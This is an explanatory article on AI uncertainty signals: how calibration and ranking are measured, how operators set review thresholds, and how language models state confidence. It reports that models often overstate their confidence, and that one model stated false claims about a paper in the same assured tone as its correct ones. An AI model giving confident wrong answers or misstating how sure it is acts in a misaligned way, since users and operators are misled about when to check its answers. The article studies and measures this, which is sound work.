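# Which AI uncertainty signals are reliable enough to show to users or to act on

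## What uncertainty signals are and what makes one usable

An uncertainty signal is any number, phrase, mark or set of candidate answers that comes with an AI system's answer and indicates how likely that answer is to be wrong. Examples include a percentage under a chatbot's reply, a coloured underline beneath a doubtful date, and a hidden score that sends some replies to a clerk before a customer sees them. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording alone is a poor guide. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the wider field, notes that people may not question a wrong prediction given with 95% confidence, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone decides.

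Operators and users both rely on these signals. The operator is the organisation or person that builds a service on a model and decides what happens to the model's answers. The user reads an answer and decides what to do with it.

### How the signals arise

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next position. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15 and "Melbourne" 0.05 (invented figures that ignore the rest of the vocabulary). Software that always picks the most likely token would write "Canberra" every time, but it is common to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which would produce the wrong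 city in about one run out of five.

These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not whether the claim is true. A model can split its probability between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" even when the place is not in doubt, and it can assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong name.

The simplest signal to obtain is stated confidence, which researchers call verbalized confidence. It is obtained by asking the model how sure it is. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) ask for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the model generates the number token by token, like the rest of its text.

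Token probability is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Software usually handles its logarithm, the logprob, because logprobs add up to a figure for the whole answer:

log P(answer | question) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens)

Each extra token can only lower this total, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones regardless of accuracy. Token entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens, including those the software didn't pick. For the Canberra figures above, it is 0.88 bits. It would be 1.58 bits if the three cities were equally likely, and zero if one token had all the probability.

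Sample agreement is the share of answers that agree when a model is asked the same question several times. If seven of ten answers name Canberra, agreement is 0.7. A person or program has to decide which answers count as the same, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so ten differently worded answers with the same meaning give zero. Both signals require running the model several times per question.

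A prediction set replaces the single answer with a list, such as {Canberra, Sydney}. A longer list means more uncertainty. The operator uses questions with known answers to build the lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. This rate is an average over many questions and holds only if new questions resemble those used to build the lists.

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues, without reporting a new method, that most current methods for estimating uncertainty measure how consistent a model's output is with itself, not whether the output is correct. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has perfect sample agreement. This is a fair description of how the signals are produced, but they may still be useful if self-consistency goes along with correctness often enough. The only way to find out is to collect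 answers, check whether they are correct, and compare the results with the signals.

### Acting on a signal and showing it

An operator can use a signal in an automated rule. For example, a claims service might pay a claim when the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise escalate it to a human reviewer or a stronger model. The score's scale hardly matters. It could run from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 17, as long as right answers mostly score above the threshold and wrong ones below, and the operator knows the error rate above it. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be.

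When a signal is shown to users, its scale matters a great deal, because they will probably take "80% sure" to mean something like an 80% chance that the answer is right. The aim is appropriate reliance, meaning that users accept right answers and reject or check wrong ones. Showing the same high figure beside every answer cannot achieve this, even if the figure is accurate on average, because it gives users no reason to check one answer rather than another.

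### Calibration and ranking ability

Uncertainty signals can be judged on calibration and on ranking ability, and a good score on one is no evidence of a good score on the other. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a signal is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it marks 80% are right. Ranking ability is how well the signal places right answers above wrong ones.

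The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect, but it is easy to reach without knowing anything about individual answers. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy, and *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reading ECE on its own for this reason.

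The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The score improves with calibration and with the separation of easy cases from hard ones, so the rain forecaster scores worse for not separating them. Because the score combines the two, a middling result does not show which one is at fault.

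The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, while stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and sample agreement moves in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples.

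The risk–coverage curve is closer to the problem an operator faces. It plots the error rate among answers above a confidence threshold (the risk) against the share of all answers above it (the coverage), as the threshold is lowered. A useful signal keeps the risk low until coverage is high. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes this in one number, and lower is better.

Calibration is much easier to repair than ranking. Recalibration maps each raw score to the accuracy observed on cases with checked answers, and a mapping that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranking nearly unchanged. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), an order-preserving correction cut the system's ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, while AURC only changed from 0.079 to 0.076.

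### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Signal A is 95% for all 100 answers. Signal B is 95% for 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 90% for the other 50, of which 22 are right.

A's ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. For B, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01 in the group marked 95% (accuracy 0.96) and 0.46 in the group marked 90% (accuracy 0.44). Each group holds half the answers, so B's ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.235, which is about as bad as A's.

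AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, and counts a tie as half. Every pair is a tie under Signal A, so its AUROC is 0.5. Signal B gives the right answer the higher score in 48 × 28 = 1,344 pairs. Another 712 pairs are ties, 96 within the 95% group and 616 within the 90% group, so its AUROC is (1,344 + 356) / 2,100, or about 0.81.

| Measure | Signal A | Signal B |
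|---|---|---|
| ECE, raw | 0.25 | 0.235 |
| Brier score, raw | 0.273 | 0.248 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.21 | 0.142 |
| Error rate when acting on the more confident half | 30% on average (any half will do) | 4% |

Only Signal B can support a decision, and only after recalibration. An operator who wants to act on answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, and who uses B's raw numbers, acts on all 100 answers, including 30 wrong ones. Recalibration changes B's 95% to 96% and its 90% to 44%. The operator then acts on 50 answers, two of them wrong, and escalates the other 50, of which 28 are wrong and 22 are right. These figures slightly overstate B's performance because the same 100 answers both set the correction and test it. Recalibrating Signal A gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, which matches the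 overall accuracy but doesn't help the operator decide which answers to check.

The ECE of 0.235 also depends on the choice of bins, which published figures tend to hide. Here, the 95% answers and the 90% answers fall into separate bins. A single bin from 90% to 100% would contain all of B's answers, which would lower the ECE to 0.225 and hide the large gap in the weaker group. Lin and colleagues report that the number and type of bins can change which of several methods ranks first.

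At least one real model behaves much like Signal A. Hobelsberger and colleagues gave 988 grade-school mathematics problems to Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65.1% of its answers were right. The AUROC was 0.548, barely above chance. The model dates from 2024 and is tiny by current standards, so the result shows that this failure happens but doesn't establish how common it is among the best systems.

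Good overall figures can also mislead. In one case, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that sort requests into fixed categories, measured an ECE of 0.045 over all requests in Portuguese but 0.312 over those about dates and times. The paper acknowledges that small groups inflate ECE somewhat, but this is hardly enough to explain a sevenfold difference. A user who mostly asks about appointments would see badly wrong confidence scores even though the system's overall ECE is excellent.

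AUROC likewise depends on the mix of questions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. On Jeopardy questions put to the open model Marin 8B, a signal based on agreement among the model's most likely answers had an AUROC of 0.886 over the full set, but 0.760 on the questions that one version got right and another got wrong. Part of the higher figure probably comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, which is less useful to an operator whose cases are all about equally hard.

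### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

A model's answers can vary for different reasons, which call for different responses. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) contrasts a clear question about an obscure fact, where the model may not know the one right answer, with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has no single answer until somebody names the sport. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty in the question or the task aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that this division is a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, and that the same variation can be classed as either depending on the model one assumes.

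Despite that caution, the distinction still matters in practice. Missing knowledge calls for looking the fact up or handing the case to someone who knows, while an unclear question calls for asking what the user meant. Lin and colleagues observe that a method that combines both into one number cannot identify the right response.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which can be validly answered with "dyslexia" or "anagram", depending on how the question is read. Suppose ten sampled answers split evenly between the two, and ten sampled answers to an unambiguous question about a treaty split evenly between two years. Sample agreement is 0.5 in both cases, but the first user should rephrase the question and the second should check a reference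 book. A display reading "50% confident" would not help either user decide what to do.

More samples would not fix this. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no score computed only from the model's distribution over answers can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The proof concerns well-posed questions with several valid answers, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin is only one of the options. Suppose a model gives a distribution p over K answers. If the true distribution of valid answers equals p, the model has nothing left to learn, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If instead the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability in p, that probability is at most 1/K, and the epistemic uncertainty, measured as the divergence of p from the truth, is at least log K. Any score computed from p alone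 is the same in both cases. Stated confidence is not a function of that distribution, so the proof doesn't cover it, but readers still can't tell from a percentage alone which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

In *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), all 16 uncertainty signals tested scored lower when questions had several valid answers, and when clear questions were mixed with ones missing necessary context. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions: a clear one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one stripped of the context needed to answer it. They tested the signals on five models, scoring each signal from 0 (no better than discarding answers at random) to 1 (discarding wrong answers first). Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the clear questions, 0.429 on those with several valid answers, and 0.444 on the mixture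 of clear and stripped questions. Stated confidence scored 0.611, 0.262 and 0.422, respectively.

The errors ran in opposite directions. Questions with several valid answers made the models look less certain than they should, because probability was spread over all the acceptable answers. When context was missing, the models often looked too certain, because they picked one reading and answered it consistently, almost never asking what the user meant. An unclear question can therefore produce either an even split, as in the dyslexia example, or misleading agreement among the answers. Goloburda and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and may behave differently.

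Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of natural search-style questions are ambiguous in some way. They put the share at about 16% even in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that researchers usually treat as having one answer per question. When they added ambiguity labels to help predict errors, some signals improved by more than 10 points on a 100-point version of the same scale. But the signals were poor at detecting ambiguity themselves. On one dataset, semantic entropy identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54, while a classifier reading the model's internal activations reached 0.73. An operator who wants the system to know when to ask a clarifying question, such as "which championship?", needs a separate check for ambiguity in the user's question before interpreting the spread of the answers.

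## Decide what the signal must predict and what a mistake costs

An operator can check past cases for events, such as a wrong refund, a misread question, or a reply that a supervisor would have corrected, but not for whether the model was uncertain. The same answers get different labels depending on the event, so a signal may predict one event well and another badly. The operator therefore has to choose the event before choosing the signal.

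### Four events worth predicting

| Event | A past case counts when | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | a checker finds the answer wrong | look it up or withhold it |
| One claim in a long answer is wrong | a checker finds that claim wrong | check or remove the claim |
| The question is ambiguous | the right answer depends on something the user left out | ask the user |
| A stronger model or a person would do better | the model's answer is wrong and theirs is right | escalate |

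For long answers, it matters whether the signal scores the whole answer or individual claims. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole summary is right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. An accurate signal for the whole summary would give every such summary that same score, without identifying the claim that needs checking. If only one figure in the summary triggers a payment, the operator should label and score that figure alone.

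For ambiguous questions, someone has to decide which replies count as right. When a question was stripped of its context, Goloburda and colleagues counted a reply as right only if it asked for clarification. A support desk that also accepts lucky guesses would label the same replies differently and could prefer a different signal. *From Answers to Interpretations* proposes measuring ambiguity from the plausible readings of the question before the model answers, so the system doesn't generate answers it would discard in order to ask the user. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical question answering, calls for a check fast enough to fit within the response time.

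Some unclear cases need a different remedy. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a model that moderates online content can return one code for missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, and another for a gap in the moderation policy. Missing evidence sends the case to a senior reviewer, while a policy gap prompts a change to the guidelines.

### Errors that escalation does not fix

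Suppose a small model answers 30 questions, and we can escalate any of them to a large model. Both models get the ten easy questions right and the ten hard ones wrong. Only the large model gets the ten medium ones right. The small model's uncertainty score is 0.1 on the easy questions, 0.5 on the medium ones and 0.9 on the hard ones.

This score predicts the small model's errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But escalation only helps on the medium questions. The medium questions score above the ten easy ones and below the ten hard ones, so the AUROC for predicting where the large model would do better is only 0.5. An operator who has the budget for ten escalations and picks the ten most uncertain answers will escalate all ten hard questions and correct none of them.

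The numbers are invented, but *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which escalation helps only at medium difficulty. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) studied small models that hand individual steps to a larger one, and found that how often the larger model rescued a failed step varied sharply with the type of failure.

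Whether to escalate a case to a second model depends on each model's chance of being right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that, for a pair of classifiers, the best rule is to escalate when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of calling the second model, with the cost of an error set to 1. The first model's confidence is enough if it ranks cases in the same order as this difference does, as it does, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every case.

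Calling a second model whenever the first has low confidence can fail when the second is a specialist. A model trained on tax law may be excellent on tax questions and poor on employment questions, yet it would receive both whenever the first model was unsure. This rule also wastes money where the recorded labels are partly random, because the second model can't predict them any better. The operator doesn't know the second model's chance of being right before calling it, but can estimate it from past cases that both models answered. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained small predictors on such cases, and these clearly beat confidence alone with specialist models, noisy labels and data that had changed since training.

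### Setting the threshold from two costs

If review always produces the right answer, the operator only needs the probability that the model's answer is right. The threshold then follows from Chow's reject rule, which dates from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c_r the cost of a review. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, and review costs c_r either way. Acting is therefore at least as cheap when

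(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_r, or p ≥ 1 − c_r / c_w

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 if a review costs half as much as an error and 0.99 if a review costs a hundredth as much. If a review costs more than an error, the threshold is negative and no case should go to review.

This version assumes that acting on a right answer costs nothing. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the more general ratio (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c), where w_r is the cost of rejecting a case, w_c the cost of getting it right and w_e the cost of getting it wrong. The threshold is one minus this ratio. Suppose a review costs 2, an error costs 20, and a right answer without review gains the business 1, so w_c is −1. The threshold falls from 0.90 to 1 − 3/21, or about 0.86.

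The earlier example had 100 answers, 70 of them right. If a review costs 2, an error costs 20 and a right answer gains nothing, the threshold is 0.90. Signal A gives every answer 95%. Signal B gives 95% to 50 answers, 48 of them right, and 90% to the other 50, 22 of them right.

| Policy at a threshold of 0.90 | Cases reviewed | Wrong answers acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A or B, raw | 0 | 30 | 600 |
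| Signal A, recalibrated (reviews everything) | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Signal B, recalibrated | 50 | 2 | 140 |
| A perfect signal | 30 | 0 | 60 |

Most of the saving here comes from recalibration, even though Signal A has no ranking ability. Once its 95% is corrected to 70%, the rule sends every case to review and the cost drops from 600 to 200. Signal B's ranking ability saves only another 60. Ranking ability matters more when reviewing everything is too expensive. With a review cost of 8, the threshold would be 0.60, and recalibrated A would act on every case at a cost of 600, the same as before recalibration, while recalibrated B would reduce the cost to 440.

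### When the assumptions fail

This form of Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, every case has the same costs, and p is the true probability.

If the reviewer is right with probability q, a review costs c_r + (1 − q) × c_w on average, and the threshold becomes q − c_r / c_w. For a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. q should be estimated from cases like those sent to review, not from routine work, because reviewers may struggle with the same cases as the model. If they got only half of Signal B's weaker group right, the threshold for that group would be 0.40. The model gets 44% of that group right, so acting on its answers would then cost 560, while sending the group to review would cost 600.

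Costs also vary between cases. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) describes an assistant that is asked to rewrite a meeting note, find a supplier's current return policy, and carry out an action on a customer's account. If errors on these cost 1, 20 and 1,000, and a review costs 2, the note should never go to review, the return policy should go when confidence is below 0.90, and the account action should go when confidence is below 0.998. A single threshold of 0.90 would waste reviewers' time on notes and allow account actions with up to a 10% chance of error. Review costs can vary too, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of rejection as c(x), a separate value for each case x.

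If the probability is wrong, the rule applies a different threshold from the one the operator intended. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias μ in the probability shifts the effective threshold from the intended τ to τ − μ, and that a larger bias in either direction raises the expected cost. If τ is 0.90 and confidence is 10 points too high, the system acts whenever the true probability is above 0.80. At 0.80, the expected cost of an error is 4, twice the cost of a review.

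In practice, bias is rarely constant. Signal B's bias, for example, is almost entirely in its weaker group. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An operator could similarly set a separate threshold for each type of request, provided there are enough checked cases of each type.

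### Estimating the costs

Bachar and colleagues calculated the cost of a review as reviewing time multiplied by hourly pay, and the cost of an error as the estimated revenue lost when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. This estimate leaves out harm to the people who see the content. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Under Chow's rule, that ratio gives a confidence threshold of 0.36, so the system should act on many answers that are more likely wrong than right.

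Their own cost formula implies a different threshold, 0.68, because it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the cost of every error the system misses and also subtracts the cost of every error it catches. The dollar costs they report are therefore lower than what an operator would pay, since a caught error should add only the cost of its review.

Rough cost estimates are often good enough. With a review cost of 2, recalibrated Signal B leads to the same decisions for any error cost between about 3.6 and 50, because its two groups, at 44% and 96%, stay on opposite sides of the threshold. An operator can try the lowest and highest plausible costs and refine the estimate only if the decisions change.

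Some harms have no defensible price. Abbas and colleagues count a mistaken refund as a cost, but for a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data they set a maximum probability that the system must not exceed. They compare costs only among systems that stay within these limits. They treat the two kinds of harm separately because adding a severity score to a sum of money gives a number with no meaningful unit.

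### When ranking is enough

An operator can set a threshold without knowing what a review costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three aims: minimizing total cost, maximizing coverage (the share of cases acted on) under a limit on the error rate, and minimizing the error rate at a required coverage. It proves that the best policy has the same form for all three. The policy acts on cases whose risk is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and, if necessary, decides at random on cases exactly at the threshold.

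A score that ranks cases by their true risk is therefore enough, as long as the operator tunes the cut-off on checked cases. In the 100-answer example, raw Signal B allows three policies: act on everything at a cost of 600, act only on the answers marked 95% at a cost of 140, or review everything at a cost of 200. The operator can pick the lowest-cost policy without knowing that the answers marked 95% are right 96% of the time. Even when a formula sets the threshold, the probability only has to fall on the correct side of it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed 0.80.

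Calibration is necessary when someone uses the number itself. Users who see the probability rely on it being right, and so does anyone who calculates a threshold from costs instead of tuning it on past cases. Calibration also matters when the stakes differ between cases. If an error loses the whole payment, a payment of 1,000 with a 99% chance of being right has an expected loss of 10, while a payment of 20 with an 80% chance has an expected loss of 4. A review queue that ranks cases only by confidence, lowest first, would put the smaller payment first.

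Ranking is enough to order a queue of cases with similar stakes, or to pick the worst 5% for review when staff have no time for more. But reviewing a fixed share of cases doesn't guarantee any particular error rate among the rest. In the 100-answer example, even with a perfect ranking, reviewers would catch only five of the 30 wrong answers, and 26% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong.

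## Ask the model how confident it is

Every threshold needs a confidence score. Asking the model for one takes the least compute, since it adds only a few tokens to the reply.

### Four ways to ask

Most studies ask the model for an answer and a confidence number in the same reply. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, asks for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a blind guess among the four options. A variant asks for the two most likely answers, with a probability for each. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé), a study done at Amazon, compared the two methods on text classification with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Asking for two answers raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.689 and lowered ECE from 0.235 to 0.202, perhaps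 because a model that has to name a second answer gives it some probability.

You can also ask for the model's confidence in a second turn, after it has answered. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, a study of machine translation, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) used separate prompts for the translation and the confidence. They didn't tell the models whose translation it was, in case the models favoured their own.

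A model can express its confidence in words instead of a number. It may hedge in its prose ("this was probably in 1887") or choose from a list of labels in the prompt. Marashian and colleagues offered six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", and converted them to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.

Finally, you can ask the model for a separate probability for each claim, or even each word. The translation study sent one prompt per word, which would be expensive for a long document. A cheaper version asked once for a list of doubtful passages. Separate probabilities are useful when a reply mixes correct and incorrect claims. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped him with the paper itself. The model reproduced tables of results accurately but, in the same tone, made three false claims about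 the paper's design and code.

### A number written like any other text

A model's stated confidence varies with chance and wording, like the rest of its reply. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined a small Llama model specially trained to state its confidence. Even for one fixed answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several different confidence values, and replies with the same answer reported different confidence. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, on a second try, a different answer with 95%. These probabilities are inconsistent if only one answer can be right.

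*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely a model's stated confidence follows its internal probabilities. It covers 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which gave a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. On eight tasks with fixed options, the paper compares this number with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. On two tasks with free-text answers, it compares the number with semantic entropy over five samples.

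On the fixed-option tasks, the correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect and 0 none. The correlation between task averages was higher, at 0.48, but much of that came from mixing two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, scored higher on both measures than base models, which have not. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between task averages was −0.005. An operator who accepts or escalates single cases should use the figure for individual questions.

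A weak correlation between stated confidence and the option probabilities doesn't prove the stated confidence wrong, because the probabilities can be wrong too. Checking stated confidence against the correct answers is a better test, and it gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for the base models. The free-text tasks showed somewhat stronger correlations in instruction-tuned models, but these varied by task and model.

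Zhang and colleagues also put criticism, approval or irrelevant text in front of the prompt. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the internal probabilities. Telling the model to report those probabilities made no significant difference. The models' scores clustered more closely when all the examples in a prompt carried the same confidence score than when the examples' scores differed slightly. Because such changes to a prompt can affect the scores, an operator who rewrites it should repeat the tests.

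Stated confidence can still help rank answers. In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. A majority vote among the answers was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 75.3% when the confidence was a label and 78.3% when it was a score from 0 to 10.

### Finer scores from the same digits

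Models also tend to give the same few round numbers as confidence scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it used only eight different confidence values over the whole dataset. More than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, showed similar clustering.

With so few confidence values, an operator has few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the film-review labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. An operator who needed 98% accuracy had to send another 16% of all cases to review, even though the first threshold fell only 0.1 percentage points short.

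The Amazon study's remedy uses the token probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position, and the method averages over them:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), for d from 0 to 9

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a tens digit of 9 and 0.3 to 8, then 0.8 to a units digit of 5 and 0.2 to 0. The score is (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80) + (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 87 + 4 = 91. If the model had assigned 0.98 to the 9 and 0.02 to the 8, the same written "95" would score 93.8. The sum is an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent, although the probabilities for the second digit depend on the first.

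On the film reviews, this turned eight distinct scores into 630, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of cases instead of 39.7%. The method costs nothing extra to run, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't return. The finer scores also still need recalibration, because ECE over four datasets only went from 0.235 to 0.234. AUROC went from 0.661 to 0.670.

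Clustering can also make stated confidence look better in published comparisons than it is. Some evaluators draw straight lines between the few available thresholds, which gives credit for thresholds that nobody could use. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the area under Qwen3-32B's curve of accuracy against rejection rate was 0.758 with straight lines and 0.713 with steps.

### Training that favours confident answers

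Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, whether the model states 99% confidence or 40%. Guessing also gets a higher reward than admitting ignorance, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0.

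Yu and colleagues say that this kind of training worsens calibration, but they measured little worsening. In three small models, the training changed average ECE by between −0.002 and +0.013. But they derived confidence from repeated answers, so the calibration of the models' stated confidence may have worsened more.

Training on human preferences is another likely cause of overconfidence. People compare or rate replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like the ones people prefer. If raters prefer assured replies, the model will learn to sound assured. Podolak and Verma cite several studies that found more overconfidence after such training. The higher ECE of instruction-tuned models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation, but instruction tuning involves several kinds of training, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

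### Accuracy and calibration in recent models

According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that models could express calibrated confidence when given suitable prompts, and Tian and colleagues (2023) extended this to models that offer no access to token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2023) then found that models were often overconfident, though more capable models were less so.

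Recent figures vary widely with the questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-level questions, and models give a confidence with each answer. Its calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. An encyclopedia article on the benchmark gives the company's results as of February 2026. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has models fill gaps in proofs. Sánchez, who works at Toryx, asked 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. Each model saw either only the relevant files or a full folder that also contained many others. The table's errors for his test come from his published confidence groups.

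| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Expert exam | 45.9% | 50 (root mean square) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Expert exam | 34.4% | 46 (root mean square) |
| GPT-5 Pro | Expert exam | 31.6% | 49 (root mean square) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Expert exam | 24.4% | 67 (root mean square) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gaps in proofs | 41% | 13 (ECE) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finance, relevant files | 89.4% | 5 (ECE) |
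| Claude Fable 5 | Finance, full folder | 80.5% (answers with a stated number) | 10 (ECE) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finance, relevant files | 82.9% | 16 (ECE) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finance, full folder | 78.9% | 19 (ECE) |

The exam results probably overstate how overconfident models are on ordinary questions. Contributors could only submit questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for confident mistakes. Some answer keys may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong answers.

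On the finance questions, a confidence threshold could separate Fable 5's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, but it would mostly not work for GPT-5.6 Sol. When given only the relevant files, Fable 5 reported a confidence of 90 or more for 97 of its 123 answers. Of those, 95% were right, compared with 69% of the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 90 or more for all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and 83% were right. It may still have given right answers higher confidence than wrong ones within that range, but Sánchez's confidence groups are too broad to show this.

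The true gaps are probably smaller, because Sánchez's automatic grader marked some right answers wrong for writing "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full-folder test had a stated confidence of at least 80, but a provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. No model declined to answer.

*ConfidenceBench* reports better results for two of the models in the table. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions cover spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right. It would have had a worse score of 0.143 if it had stated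 82.7% confidence every time, so its stated confidence was somewhat useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, had the worst score at 0.367, so a newer release doesn't guarantee more reliable confidence.

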